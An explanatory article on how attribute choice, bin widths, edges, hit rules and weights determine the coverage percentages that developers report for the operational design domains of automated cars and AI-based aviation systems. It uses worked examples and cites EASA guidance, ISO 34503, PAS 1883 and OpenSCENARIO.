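# Binning, dimensionality and the meaning of coverage percentages for operational design domains

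## What a coverage percentage counts

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system's developers intend it to operate. The term is well established in automated driving, and aviation regulators now also use it for machine learning systems. Each listed condition, such as rain intensity, sun elevation or speed, is an attribute of the ODD. Coverage is the share of the ODD that a set of tests or data has reached, and developers usually give it as a percentage.

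*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) includes a real ODD from the Capri Project, which held a trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The document is the first edition of PAS 1883, a British Standards Institution (BSI) specification. The ODD allows wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, light and moderate snow, day and night, and cracks in the surface, but no potholes or ice. Some of these attributes are categories, such as whether a pothole is present. Wind and rain are continuous quantities, which cause most of the problems with coverage percentages.

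Developers want such a percentage partly because they need to know when to stop testing. Driving until the statistics are convincing would take billions of kilometres, according to de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, so developers choose test scenarios deliberately and then have to judge whether they have chosen enough. Totals don't help them judge this. De Gelder and colleagues cite an argument by Alexander and co-workers that the number of kilometres or scenarios has no upper limit, so no total amounts to 100%. The number of failures found doesn't help either, because nobody knows how many there are to find. Alexander and co-workers conclude that a useful measure has to be a percentage, and that testers must be able to reach 100% in practice.

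Engineers of conventional safety-critical software measure coverage on the code, for instance as the share of statements that the tests have executed. A neural network gets its behaviour from data, so executing its code shows little about what it has learned. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how aviation engineers instead measure how much of the ODD they have verified for AI-based functions.

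### What EASA, ISO and BSI require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written the demand into its guidance. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which deals with systems that assist people or cooperate with them. There EASA sets out numbered objectives, most of them with "anticipated" means of compliance, the kinds of evidence it expects to accept. Under objective DM-08 the applicant should check that it has identified the input space correctly, reassess the ODD itself, and verify "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". The coverage should have the "necessary level" of completeness and representativeness. Completeness means that every required combination of conditions is present, however rare it is; representativeness means that data occur in the proportions to expect in operation. (De Gelder and colleagues use "completeness"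 for something else, the amount of detail in the description of a single scenario.)

Under objective LM-16, the applicant should evaluate the trained model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". "Parameters" is EASA's word for attributes, and rain and speed are one such pair. Objective IMP-12 repeats the requirement for the component that contains the model. The wording does not specify what counts as covering a pair when both attributes vary continuously. Stefani and colleagues read it as pairwise combinatorial coverage, in which every value of one attribute must be combined with every value of the other. This is possible only after both attributes have been reduced to a finite number of values.

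EASA's method allows an applicant to divide the input space into hypercubes, boxes with one side per attribute, and count the data points in each. The divisions along each side depend on the granularity that the attribute requires, which EASA does not specify. It adds that completeness has to be assessed case by case and that this takes extensive expert judgement in most cases. A joint report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace also left the granularity open. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the joint report's demonstration as a table of mission patterns against operating environments, which the report's writers judged by eye.

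In the same paper, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center write that EASA's guidelines mandate complete ODD coverage. That is too strong for a document worded with "should" and "anticipated". Their claim that the necessary level of completeness is undetermined is better supported, since the text can be used to defend both reading DM-08 as a demand for every combination and taking the pairs of LM-16 as sufficient.

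EASA published its first public draft of rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The draft contains detailed proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second draft would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the regulations of each aviation domain. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) described its AI work to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September. It listed the first draft and the proposed issue, but no second draft and no rule in force based on either.

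The main document for road vehicles is ISO 34503:2023, an international standard for specifying an ODD. It drew on PAS 1883:2020, which BSI (2025) has since revised into guidance for applying the ISO standard. The revision adds examples and more on the grammar of an ODD description, and removes the parts that ISO has superseded.

These documents standardise a vocabulary. The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 sorts attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. It prescribes units for many attributes but does not set class boundaries for most of them. Rain intensity must be in millimetres per hour, and developers may call it light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 and a cloudburst beyond that, or they may choose other classes. Sun elevation is a range in degrees and vehicle speed is an attribute, but neither is subdivided.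 Snow is an exception, with three compulsory classes for visibility above 1 km, between 0.5 and 1 km, and below 0.5 km.

The draft international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), left the boundary of the ODD to the manufacturer's discretion. It required more detail where the system's limits call for it, so the ODD of a vehicle that can handle only light rain must specify light rain. This requirement helps determine where the ODD ends, but not how to divide it into bins. The draft also required a comparison of the test scenarios with the ODD to analyse coverage, but that clause gave no formula or target. PAS 1883:2025 is guidance, so it can recommend bins but cannot impose them. Two developers with identical vehicles and ODDs could therefore follow this scheme faithfully and report different percentages.

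### From a continuous range to a percentage

Suppose an ODD allows speeds from 0 to 120 km/h. That range contains infinitely many speeds, and a test at a steady 50 km/h covers only one of them. Even a million tests, each at a different steady speed, would cover 0% of the range, because each speed is a single point on the speed axis and has no length.

When an instrument rounds its readings, it divides a continuous quantity into bins. A speedometer that reads to the nearest 0.1 km/h distinguishes only about 1,200 speeds over a 120 km/h range, and a tester could in principle test them all. But the manufacturer chose the width of those bins for reasons unrelated to where the system might fail.

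Another approach is to count the region around each test as covered. De Gelder and colleagues describe a metric by Glasmacher and co-workers, who represent each scenario as an ellipsoid in the attribute space and divide the combined volume of the ellipsoids by an estimate of the volume that scenarios could fill. Under their assumptions, the result reaches 100% only with infinite data. Stefani and colleagues discuss a similar metric that places a sphere around each sample. Its result is highly sensitive to the sphere's radius and can exceed 100%. Someone has to choose this radius, which plays the same role as the interval width in binning.

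Most of the time developers cut the scale. A bin is one interval or category into which they cut a single attribute. A cell is one combination of bins, with one bin from each attribute considered. The grid is the set of all cells. Stefani and colleagues give the formal version, in which B₁ is the set of bins of the first attribute, B₂ that of the second, and so on up to the last of n attributes. The grid is the Cartesian product of these sets:

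grid = B₁ × B₂ × … × Bₙ

The number of cells is therefore the product of the numbers of bins. To turn a grid into a percentage one also needs a hit rule, which says when a cell counts as covered. Theirs is the usual one, that at least one data point from an executed scenario lies within the ranges of the cell. Then

coverage = covered cells / required cells

The required cells are all the cells in the grid, or those left after the developer removes combinations that cannot occur or do not matter. Stefani and colleagues accept only a result of 1 as sufficient.

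Their hit rule does not depend on the test's outcome. A run that ends in a collision covers its cell as fully as one that ends safely, so drawing conclusions about safety requires the test results as well as the coverage figure. Stefani and colleagues explicitly treat coverage as a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

The fraction has two common versions, which are both called "ODD coverage" even though their values can differ greatly. Per-attribute coverage counts each attribute's bins separately, while joint coverage counts the cells of the whole grid.

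### Twelve tests and two percentages

For example, an automated car's ODD might have three attributes. Rain intensity runs from 0 to 50 mm/h, and the developer bins it using the first three classes of PAS 1883: light (which here includes dry weather), moderate and heavy. Sun elevation runs from 0 to 60 degrees in four bins of 15 degrees, and speed from 0 to 120 km/h in twelve bins of 10 km/h. A value on the border between two bins goes in the upper one, because otherwise rain of exactly 7.6 mm/h would be both moderate and heavy.

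The attributes have 3 + 4 + 12 = 19 bins when counted separately and 3 × 4 × 12 = 144 cells when combined. The developer runs twelve tests, each with steady conditions and speed.

| Test | Rain | Sun elevation (degrees) | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | light | 0–15 | 0–10 |
| 2 | moderate | 15–30 | 10–20 |
| 3 | heavy | 30–45 | 20–30 |
| 4 | light | 45–60 | 30–40 |
| 5 | moderate | 0–15 | 40–50 |
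| 6 | heavy | 15–30 | 50–60 |
| 7 | light | 30–45 | 60–70 |
| 8 | moderate | 45–60 | 70–80 |
| 9 | heavy | 0–15 | 80–90 |
| 10 | light | 15–30 | 90–100 |
| 11 | moderate | 30–45 | 100–110 |
| 12 | heavy | 45–60 | 110–120 |

Every speed bin occurs once, every sun bin three times and every rain bin four times. All 19 bins have a hit, so per-attribute coverage is 100%. No smaller set of tests could achieve that, because a test at steady speed hits only one of the twelve speed bins.

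Joint coverage is much lower, at 8.3%. Each test falls into exactly one of the 144 cells, so twelve tests can cover at most 12 of them. This set reaches that maximum because no two of its tests share a speed.

The 132 empty cells include familiar driving conditions. Only Test 9 combines heavy rain with the sun below 15 degrees, and it runs at 80 to 90 km/h, so that combination is untested in the other eleven speed ranges. Suppose the car's cameras lost the lane markings in heavy rain and low sun at speeds above 100 km/h. All twelve tests would miss the fault, and the developer could still correctly report that testing had covered every bin of every attribute.

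Published metrics work this way. The review by de Gelder and colleagues describes a method by Weissensteiner and co-workers that breaks an ODD down into predefined scenarios and computes coverage from their continuous parameters, but considers each parameter individually and ignores combinations. In this example, 100% coverage from such a method would mean that all 19 bins were covered, and a reader who thought it meant all 144 cells would overrate the testing by a factor of twelve.

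### The choices behind a figure

Even the 8.3% depends on decisions the developer made before or after running the twelve tests, not only on the tests themselves. The example is small enough to show the effect of changing each decision.

The percentage depends first on which attributes the developer lists, and conditions left off the list don't affect it. If the developer removes sun elevation, the grid shrinks to 36 cells, the tests still fall into 12 of them, and joint coverage rises to 33.3%. If the developer instead adds cloud cover in three classes, the grid grows to 432 cells and joint coverage drops to 2.8%.

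Coverage also depends on the range of each attribute. If the ODD extended to violent rain, up to 100 mm/h, it would have a fourth rain bin and 192 cells, and the same tests would score 6.25% jointly and 95% per attribute. The car and the tests would be unchanged, but the developer would be claiming a wider ODD. Where a test falls within a range also depends on how developers measure the attribute. Khastgir requires them to state the period and area over which they average rain intensity, because rain varies within seconds and within tens of metres. A ten-second burst at 60 mm/h in an otherwise dry minute averages 10 mm/h over that minute, which counts as heavy rain inside the example ODD, but second-by-second measurements would put the burst outside it.

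The coverage percentage also depends on bin width. If speed is divided into four bins of 30 km/h instead of twelve narrower ones, the grid has 48 cells and the twelve tests cover a quarter of them.

The hit rule can change joint coverage more than any of these. If it required ten data points in a cell, as a developer might want for statistical reasons, joint coverage would be zero. Suppose instead that the rule counts every logged data point, and that in each test the car accelerates from standstill to 120 km/h rather than holding its speed. The twelve tests pair each class of rain with each band of sun elevation exactly once, so twelve such runs would pass through all 144 cells, and joint coverage would be 100%. This rule counts a fraction of a second at 85 km/h on the way to 120, though that may not really test the car at 85 km/h. Stefani and colleagues count in this way, using a file of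 1.97 million rows of recorded aircraft states. In such data, neighbouring rows may come from a single encounter.

The order of combination is the number of attributes considered together. Coverage is 100% when attributes are taken one at a time and 8.3% when all three are taken together. LM-16 mentions pairs. The three pairs of attributes have 96 combinations of bins, and the tests hit 36 of them, or 37.5%.

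Exclusions change the denominator, and sometimes the numerator too. An ODD can make one attribute depend on another. Khastgir describes a vehicle limited to 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. If the example car had to stay below 80 km/h in heavy rain, 16 cells would leave the grid, and Tests 9 and 12 would fall outside the ODD. Coverage would then be 10 of 128 cells, or 7.8%. More often, exclusions raise the figure. In their study of an aircraft collision avoidance system, Stefani and colleagues removed roughly 60% of the combinations as infeasible or not critical. If all the tests fall within the remaining combinations, a cut of that size multiplies coverage by about 2.5.

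Finally, a coverage percentage depends on weights, which are easy to overlook because the plain formula doesn't show any. Even per-attribute coverage requires a choice of weights. The first six tests in the table hit all the rain bins, all the sun bins and half the speed bins. Pooling the bins gives 13 of 19, or 68%, whereas averaging the three attributes' percentages gives 83%, because the average gives the three rain bins together as much weight as the twelve speed bins. Joint coverage gives each of the 144 cells the same weight, whether cars meet its conditions daily or once in a decade. A developer could instead weight each cell by its exposure, the probability of meeting those conditions in operation. Twelve tests might then score far above 8.3% if they were run in everyday conditions, but close to zero if they were run in the rarest conditions of the ODD.

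## How the choice of bins moves the figure

A developer can change a coverage percentage a great deal by redrawing the bins, even for a single attribute such as speed, without running another test.

### Sixty tests in wider and narrower bins

The Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM) documents OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language for describing driving tests. One example in the documentation's *Coverage* chapter is a car that should travel at between 10 and 130 km/h, and the chapter divides this range into 12 bins of 10 km/h. Suppose a developer runs 60 tests in this range, each at a steady speed picked at random, with every speed equally likely.

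Let k be the number of equal bins and N the number of tests. One test misses a particular bin with probability 1 − 1/k. The tests are independent, so all N of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)^N, and at least one hits it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)^N. This probability is the same for every bin, so it is also the share of bins that the tests hit on average:

expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/k)^N

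| Bins | Bin width (km/h) | Expected coverage | Highest possible coverage | Random tests needed, on average, to hit every bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 99.5% | 100% | 37 |
| 120 | 1 | 39.5% | 50% | 644 |
| 1,200 | 0.1 | 4.9% | 5% | about 9,200 |

A developer gets the highest possible coverage by choosing the speeds so that no two tests fall in the same bin. Even then, 60 tests can cover at most half of 120 bins. The last column is k × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), which grows faster than the number of bins because random tests seldom hit the last few empty ones.

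When there are many bins, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−N/k), so expected coverage depends almost entirely on the average number of tests per bin. An average of one test per bin gives about 63%, and three give about 95%. A developer who makes the bins ten times narrower therefore needs about ten times as many random tests to report the same percentage.

Random testing covers the most bins, on average, when all speeds are equally likely. If nine tenths of the tests were spread evenly over four of the 12 bins and the rest evenly over the other eight, expected coverage would drop from 99.5% to 69%. A result far below the formula's value therefore means that the tests are clustered.

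In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Stefani and colleagues divided the aircraft's vertical rate in their collision avoidance data into 100 bins and reported that 64.35% of them contained data. If the 1.97 million rows were independent and evenly spread, the expected figure would be indistinguishable from 100%, so the gaps can't come from a shortage of data. The simulated aircraft mostly flew at the few climb and descent rates that the system commands, so more runs of the same kind would leave most of the gaps open. The figure of 64.35% is also puzzling, because the share of 100 bins that contain data has to be a whole percentage. Either the number of bins was not 100 or the calculation was not a simple count.

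### Splitting and merging bins

Narrower bins almost always lower coverage, as they do in the table. The exceptions matter because they let a developer raise the figure.

Cutting every bin into the same number of pieces can never raise coverage. Suppose the tests cover c of k bins, and the developer cuts each bin into m pieces. A covered bin has at most m covered pieces and an empty bin has none, so the tests cover at most cm of the km pieces:

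new coverage ≤ cm / km = c / k

Coverage stays the same only if every piece of every covered bin contains a test. The pieces can have different widths. The argument also works for any fixed number of required hits, because a piece with five hits must lie in a bin with at least five hits.

The proof holds only if the old bin edges stay in place. For example, tests at 20 and 60 km/h both fall in the first of two bins, 10–70 and 70–130 km/h, so coverage is 50%. With three narrower bins, 10–50, 50–90 and 90–130 km/h, the tests fall in different bins and coverage rises to 67%.

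The proof also holds only if the developer splits every bin. If there are two bins and the tests have hit only one, coverage is 50%. If that bin contains nine tests at different speeds, the developer can split it into nine bins with one test each and leave the empty bin whole. Nine of the ten bins are then covered, so coverage is 90%. Merging empty bins also raises coverage. If three of 12 bins are covered, coverage is 25%, but if the developer merges the nine empty bins into one, it becomes three out of four, or 75%.

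Developers can have a good reason to split bins unevenly. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage*, Stefani and colleagues recommend finer bins wherever an attribute has more influence on safety. But developers also have good reason to run more tests in those regions, so the tests will often have already hit the additional bins. One remedy is to weight each bin by its width. The covered pieces of a bin can't be wider than the bin itself, so splitting can't raise the weighted coverage, however selectively the developer does it. Coverage in the two-bin example would stay at 50% or fall.

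Bin width can also change which of two test sets has the higher coverage. Suppose set A has 12 tests, one in the middle of each 10 km/h bin, and set B has 40 tests spaced 1 km/h apart from 50.5 to 89.5 km/h. With 12 bins, A scores 100% and B scores 33%. With 120 bins, A scores 10% and B still scores 33%. Once the bins are so narrow that no two tests in a set share one, the set with more tests always has the higher coverage.

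The same effect occurs outside driving. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) used bins to compare the diversity of patterns found by several search algorithms. The ranking of the algorithms was mostly stable, but it changed in some cases with more than ten bins per dimension, where each pattern fell in its own bin. The researchers chose seven bins per dimension.

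An obvious safeguard is to fix the bins before looking at the coverage. *Coverage-Driven Verification*, by Stefani and colleagues, sets the number of bins by analysing how sensitive one attribute is to bin count, and doesn't let developers adjust that number to reach 100%. The paper then gives the other aircraft's speed 20 bins instead of the usual 100, because 100 would have left some bins sparsely populated, and reports 100% coverage. It justifies the change with a statistical rule of thumb that the expected count in each bin should be at least five data points. But it compares the speeds with a uniform distribution, under which 100 bins would need only 500 rows inside the range to meet that threshold. The data has 1.97 million rows, so the rule of thumb could justify the wider bins only if nearly all of them lay outside the range.

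### Edges, scales, ranges and required hits

Two sets of bins with the same width can give different coverage figures. Suppose a developer tests just below and just above three speed limits, at 48, 52, 68, 72, 88 and 92 km/h. If the bin edges are at multiples of ten, the tests fall into six of the 12 bins, and coverage is 50%. If the developer moves the inner edges by 5 km/h, to 15, 25 and so on up to 125, each pair of tests falls into one bin. There are then 13 bins, counting a half-width bin at each end, and coverage is 23%. Measurement noise can also add coverage when an edge is at a round number. A car tested twice at a nominal 50 km/h may record 49.9 and then 50.1, and so cover two bins.

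Bins that are equal on a linear scale are unequal on a logarithmic one. A developer might divide rain between 0.1 and 100 mm/h into three bins of about 33 mm/h each. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal ratios, the three bins would be 0.1–1, 1–10 and 10–100 mm/h. Tests at 0.5, 3 and 20 mm/h cover only one of the linear bins but all three logarithmic ones. Tests at 20, 50 and 80 mm/h cover all three linear bins but only one logarithmic bin. Testing in heavy rain therefore tends to raise coverage more with linear bins, while testing in light rain raises it more with logarithmic bins.

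A third option is to use quantiles, which put the same share of a dataset into each bin. The coverage figure then depends on which dataset is used to set the bin edges. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) offers equal-count bins as one way to estimate how reliably a perception system detects objects, which makes sense because each estimate rests on the same amount of data. But such bins would be useless for measuring coverage if their edges came from the tests themselves, because every bin would contain tests and coverage would always be 100%.

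Setting bin edges at quantiles of operational data avoids this circularity. Vermeulen (2024) used percentiles from 27 years of records at 64 weather stations to define extreme rainfall in South Africa. Bins based on such records are wider where conditions are rarer, so a single test may count as covering a wide range of extreme rain. The edges would also differ in another climate.

The ends of the range affect the coverage figure as much as the bin edges inside it. If 60 tests hit every bin up to 100 km/h and none above, they cover nine of 12 bins, or 75%. A developer who lowers the top of the range to 100 km/h can report 100%. This is honest if the car can't exceed 100 km/h, but otherwise it hides the lack of tests above that speed.

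An open-ended top bin hides gaps in another way. The highest optional rain class in PAS 1883:2020 starts at 100 mm/h and has no upper limit, whereas *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) puts natural rainfall as high as 300 mm/h. One test in each of the five classes gives 100% coverage, even if the heaviest rain tested was 101 mm/h. If the developer split the top class into four 50 mm/h bins, from 100 to 300 mm/h, the same tests would cover five of eight bins, or 62.5%. Weighting bins by width doesn't help, because an open-ended bin has no finite width.

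The two papers from the German Aerospace Center show how much the choice of bins can vary within one research group. Both use data from the group's earlier simulations to study a vertical collision avoidance system.

| Attribute | *From High-Dimensional Spaces* (April 2026) | *Coverage-Driven Verification* (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | ±1,500 ft in 100 bins of 30 ft | ±2,800 ft in 100 bins of 56 ft |
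| Own vertical rate | ±3,200 ft/min in 32 bins of 200 ft/min | ±3,200 ft/min in 100 bins of 64 ft/min |
| Time to closest approach | 0–60 s in 60 bins of 1 s | 0–40 s in 100 bins of 0.4 s |

In the April paper, Stefani and colleagues chose altitude bins slightly smaller than the height of an Airbus A320, which is about 39 ft. The August paper kept 100 bins but nearly doubled the altitude range, so its bins are taller than the aircraft. Its data on time to closest approach also spanned almost four times the stated range and included negative times, which occur after the aircraft have passed each other. The reported coverage of 100% applies only to the data between 0 and 40 seconds. These differences are excusable because both papers present their numbers as demonstrations of a method, but their coverage figures can't sensibly be compared with each other.

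Requiring more hits per bin lowers coverage, sometimes abruptly. With 60 random tests and 12 speed bins, each bin gets five tests on average. Expected coverage is 99.5% if a bin needs one hit, 57% if it needs five, and 2.6% if it needs ten. ASAM gives the example of a developer who wants to see each combination at least 50 times in street driving. Sixty tests could give at most one of the 12 bins 50 hits, so coverage could not exceed 8.3%.

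Developers can also tell the software to ignore certain values. In the earlier example, the tests hit nine of 12 speed bins and none above 100 km/h. If the developer ignores speeds above 100 km/h and removes their bins, coverage rises to 100%. If the software discards the data but keeps the bins, coverage stays at 75% and cannot rise.

### When is rain heavy?

Long-established classes for rain intensity differ between agencies, so they do not by themselves settle which bins to use. *AFMAN 15-111* (2019), a US Air Force manual on weather observation, classifies rain as light up to 0.10 inches an hour, moderate up to 0.30 inches (about 7.6 mm) and heavy above that. iHydro Sarawak's *Hourly Rainfall Data on 22-11-2026* (2026), from the Malaysian state's public drainage department, uses light for 0.5 to 10 mm in an hour, moderate for 11 to 30, heavy for 31 to 60 and very heavy above 60. Rain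 of 8 mm in an hour is therefore heavy for the US Air Force but light in Sarawak, where tropical downpours are common.

The Sarawak page also lists hourly readings from 15 stations, which recorded rain in 31 station-hours that day. If an automated car had driven through exactly those 31 conditions, sorting the readings into each of three sets of classes in turn would give three coverage figures.

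| Classes | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Above heavy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AFMAN 15-111* | 21 | 4 | 6 | no such class | 3 of 3, or 100% |
| PAS 1883:2020 (optional) | 21 | 4 | 6 | 0 in two classes | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| iHydro Sarawak | 27 | 4 | 0 | 0 in one class | 2 of 4, or 50% |

The wettest hour brought 17 mm of rain. A developer who used the Air Force classes could count that hour as "heavy", which has no upper limit, and report complete coverage of rain intensity. The British classes have nearly the same boundaries up to that point but add two higher classes, which the readings don't reach.

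Small differences in a boundary matter too. According to *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025), the Finnish Meteorological Institute treats rain as heavy from 7 mm/h, while a road-weather data service uses more than 7.6. Three of the Sarawak readings, one of 7.0 and two of 7.5, are heavy only by the Finnish boundary, which would raise the number of heavy hours from six to nine. Engineers sometimes use much higher boundaries. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019), a computer vision paper, describes about 10 mm/h as moderate and more than 50 as heavy. So if developers say they tested a vision system in "heavy rain", the rate could have been 8 mm/h or 60.

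PAS 1883:2020 (Khastgir, 2020) doesn't resolve this, because its rain classes are optional. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) lets whoever defines an ODD choose its level of detail, though the definition should be objective. The standard's rainfall provisions are in a separate clause, 10.2.4. The safest practice under either document is to report each class's boundaries in millimetres per hour next to its name.

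Even with the same boundary, observers can classify the same rain differently, depending on how they measure it. Under the Air Force manual, an observer can judge intensity from the amount that falls in six minutes, or by eye, counting rain as heavy when it seems to fall in sheets. The averaging period also matters. A shower of 4 mm in six minutes, in an otherwise dry hour, is heavy by the manual and light in Sarawak. The Sarawak classes also leave a gap between light and moderate. The gauges report in steps of 0.5 mm, so a reading of 10.5 mm is possible but belongs to neither class.

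Where the rain is measured matters even on a test track with controlled sprinklers. For *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), a dataset of lidar and other sensor recordings in artificial rain, researchers set the rain to a nominal 10 mm/h. Wind made it uneven, with measured intensities of 8 to 14 mm/h in the main area and below 2 mm/h beyond 80 metres. By the British classes, the rain was heavy in the main area and light at the far end. The run could count towards either bin, depending on whether the developer measured the rain at the car or at the object the car had to detect.

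### The coverage language of OpenSCENARIO

OpenSCENARIO DSL 2.1 requires developers to write down many of these choices. A developer adds a `cover` directive that names a quantity to record, then sets options. ASAM calls the options "arguments" and the bins "buckets".

| Element | Effect |
|---|---|
| `range` | sets the lowest and highest values |
| `every` | cuts the range into bins of equal width |
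| `buckets` | lists the edges, so that bins can have different widths |
| `target` | sets how many hits a bin needs |
| `ignore` | discards recorded values that meet a condition |
| `event` | sets the moment at which the software records the value |
| `override` | replaces the options of an existing definition |

The `buckets` list [1, 2, 6.5, 10] produces three bins: 1–2, 2–6.5 and 6.5–10. A developer can use either `buckets` or `range` with `every`, but not both. The chapter is unclear about which bin a value on an edge belongs to. In the list above, 2 is both the end of one bin and the start of the next. In the 12-bin speed example, the first bin is 10 to 19 km/h, which leaves out 19.5 unless speeds are whole numbers.

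The `event` option can matter more than the bins. The software records one value when the event occurs, and by default the event is the end of the scenario. If every test ends with the car at a standstill, every recorded speed is zero, and coverage of the range from 10 to 130 km/h is 0% however fast the car drove. ASAM's example instead records the speed when a lane change begins, which is more informative because that is when speed matters to the manoeuvre.

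If a developer specifies no bins, the type of the variable determines them. A yes-or-no variable has two bins, and a list of named values has one bin per value. A number that fits in a byte also has one bin per value, so up to 256. Larger numeric types have five: the minimum, the maximum, and low, medium and high in between. Sixty values drawn uniformly at random from a byte's range would cover about 21% of its bins. The same values stored in a larger type would almost certainly cover at least the three middle bins, or 60%. If the minimum and maximum bins contain only the extreme values, random values of a continuous quantity would almost never cover more than 60%.

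`override` lets a project adapt a coverage definition from a shared library without editing the library. In ASAM's example, the original definition divides a speed difference of 1 to 20 km/h into steps of 5. A later line in another file changes the step to 4 and ignores values from 10 to 13 km/h. Suppose four tests recorded differences of 3, 8, 13 and 18 km/h. In whole numbers, the original bins are 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20, and the tests cover all four. The new bins are 1–4, 5–8, 9–12, 13–16 and 17–20. The software discards the 13, and the other three tests cover three of the five bins, so coverage falls from 100% to 60%. The last value set for each option takes effect, and the change carries over to every combined measure that uses the item. An auditor therefore has to see the final definitions as well as the library's.

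ASAM says the resulting grade is usually the share of bins with observed values. This description doesn't mention `target`, so it is unclear whether a bin with three hits counts when its target is five. The effect of `ignore` is also unclear, because in one passage ignored values aren't added to a bin's count, while in another `ignore` is a way to change the default bins. The chapter then notes that "coverage grade calculation is not part of the current specification". Two tools can therefore follow the language exactly and report different percentages from the same definitions and test results. The language still improves on a bare percentage because it records the range, edges and target in a form that other people can read.

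### Grounds for choosing bins

Safety standards for AI mostly leave the choice of bins open. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) found that ISO/PAS 8800:2024 and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance on data safety both require coverage of the operating conditions, but leave the bin boundaries to standards for particular fields or, where none exist, to experts. In the paper's simplified example, speed has two bins, up to 50 km/h and above, so two tests could cover it completely.

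Such wide bins require few tests but can miss a great deal. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that reducing continuous quantities to a finite set of tests may eliminate rare, critical scenarios in advance. This happens if developers test one typical value per bin, because the values in between are then never tested on a track or in simulation. Very narrow bins avoid this but require more tests than anyone can run. Developers have several grounds for choosing an intermediate width.

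Physics can help set the bin edges. At constant deceleration, braking distance grows with the square of speed. If a car brakes at 5 m/s², braking distance differs by about 2 metres across the bin from 10 to 20 km/h and by about 19 metres across the bin from 120 to 130. Twelve bins with equal differences in braking distance would start with 10–39 km/h and end with 124–130. These edges are the same for any constant deceleration. But physics doesn't determine the number of bins, which depends on how many metres of difference someone decides are acceptable. It also doesn't determine which quantity to measure. Khastgir notes that the effect of rain may depend on the sizes of the drops as well as on the total amount, so two showers in the same bin could affect a sensor differently.

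Sensors set a lower limit on useful bin width. The method in *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* estimates rain intensity from a car's laser scanner with a typical error of 2.4 mm/h, after the most uncertain estimates are removed. The British class for moderate rain is about 5 mm/h wide. If the errors were normally distributed, nearly three in ten estimates for rain in the middle of the class would fall outside it. *Rain*, a study of rainfall as a series of separate events, found that even precise rain gauges typically register nothing below 0.1 mm and so miss a considerable fraction of events. A "dry" bin based on gauge data will therefore contain some drizzle. A bin that is wide enough to measure can still be far too wide for the system.

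Ideally, bins would be narrower where the system is more sensitive to the variable. If a camera's detection distance fell by 2 metres for each additional millimetre of rain per hour, and the developer would tolerate a change of 10 metres within a bin, the bins could be 5 mm/h wide. The *Proof of concept report* from NPL and the Met Office, the UK's measurement institute and weather service, takes a step in this direction by linking rainfall to a sensor's maximum range and then to the ODD. But to choose bins this way, the developer must already know how the system responds, and a neural network's behaviour may change sharply where nobody expected. Whether the system behaves uniformly within a bin has to be tested, however the edges are chosen. Because the system's response is hard to know in advance, Stefani and colleagues relied on expert judgment in *From High-Dimensional Spaces*. They thought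 that time to closest approach deserved finer bins where pilots still have time to react, but used equal bins to keep the demonstration simple.

Statistics has a theory of bin width, developed for histograms. A histogram estimates how densely data lie along a scale, and with N data points and bins of width h its average squared error is approximately

1/(Nh) + Rh²/12

where R measures how steeply the true density varies. The first term is variance, which is large when narrow bins contain few points. The second is squared bias, which is large when wide bins flatten real variation. The sum is smallest when h = (6/(RN))^(1/3). Since nobody knows R in advance, Scott's rule substitutes the value for a normal distribution and sets the width at 3.49 times the standard deviation, divided by the cube root of N.

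For the 60 random speeds, Scott's rule gives bins of about 31 km/h, or four bins across the range. The chance that any of them is empty is about one in eight million. With 60,000 tests, the rule gives 39 bins, each with about 1,500 tests. The number of bins grows much more slowly than the number of tests, so evenly spread tests will score practically 100% almost regardless of how many there are. The rule gives a good picture of where the data lie, as its designer intended, but it contains no information about the system under test, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether testing was sufficient.

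The same trade-off is more useful when a developer applies it to the system's performance. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* estimates the probability that a perception system detects an object in each bin. More bins leave fewer data points in each, which widens the statistical uncertainty. Larger bins narrow it but need an added margin, because performance varies within each bin. In the speed example, a bin with five random tests and no failures is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%. If the developer treats the whole range as one bin and all 60 tests pass, the upper limit falls to about 5%, but that is an average over the range, and the car could still fail every time above 125 km/h.

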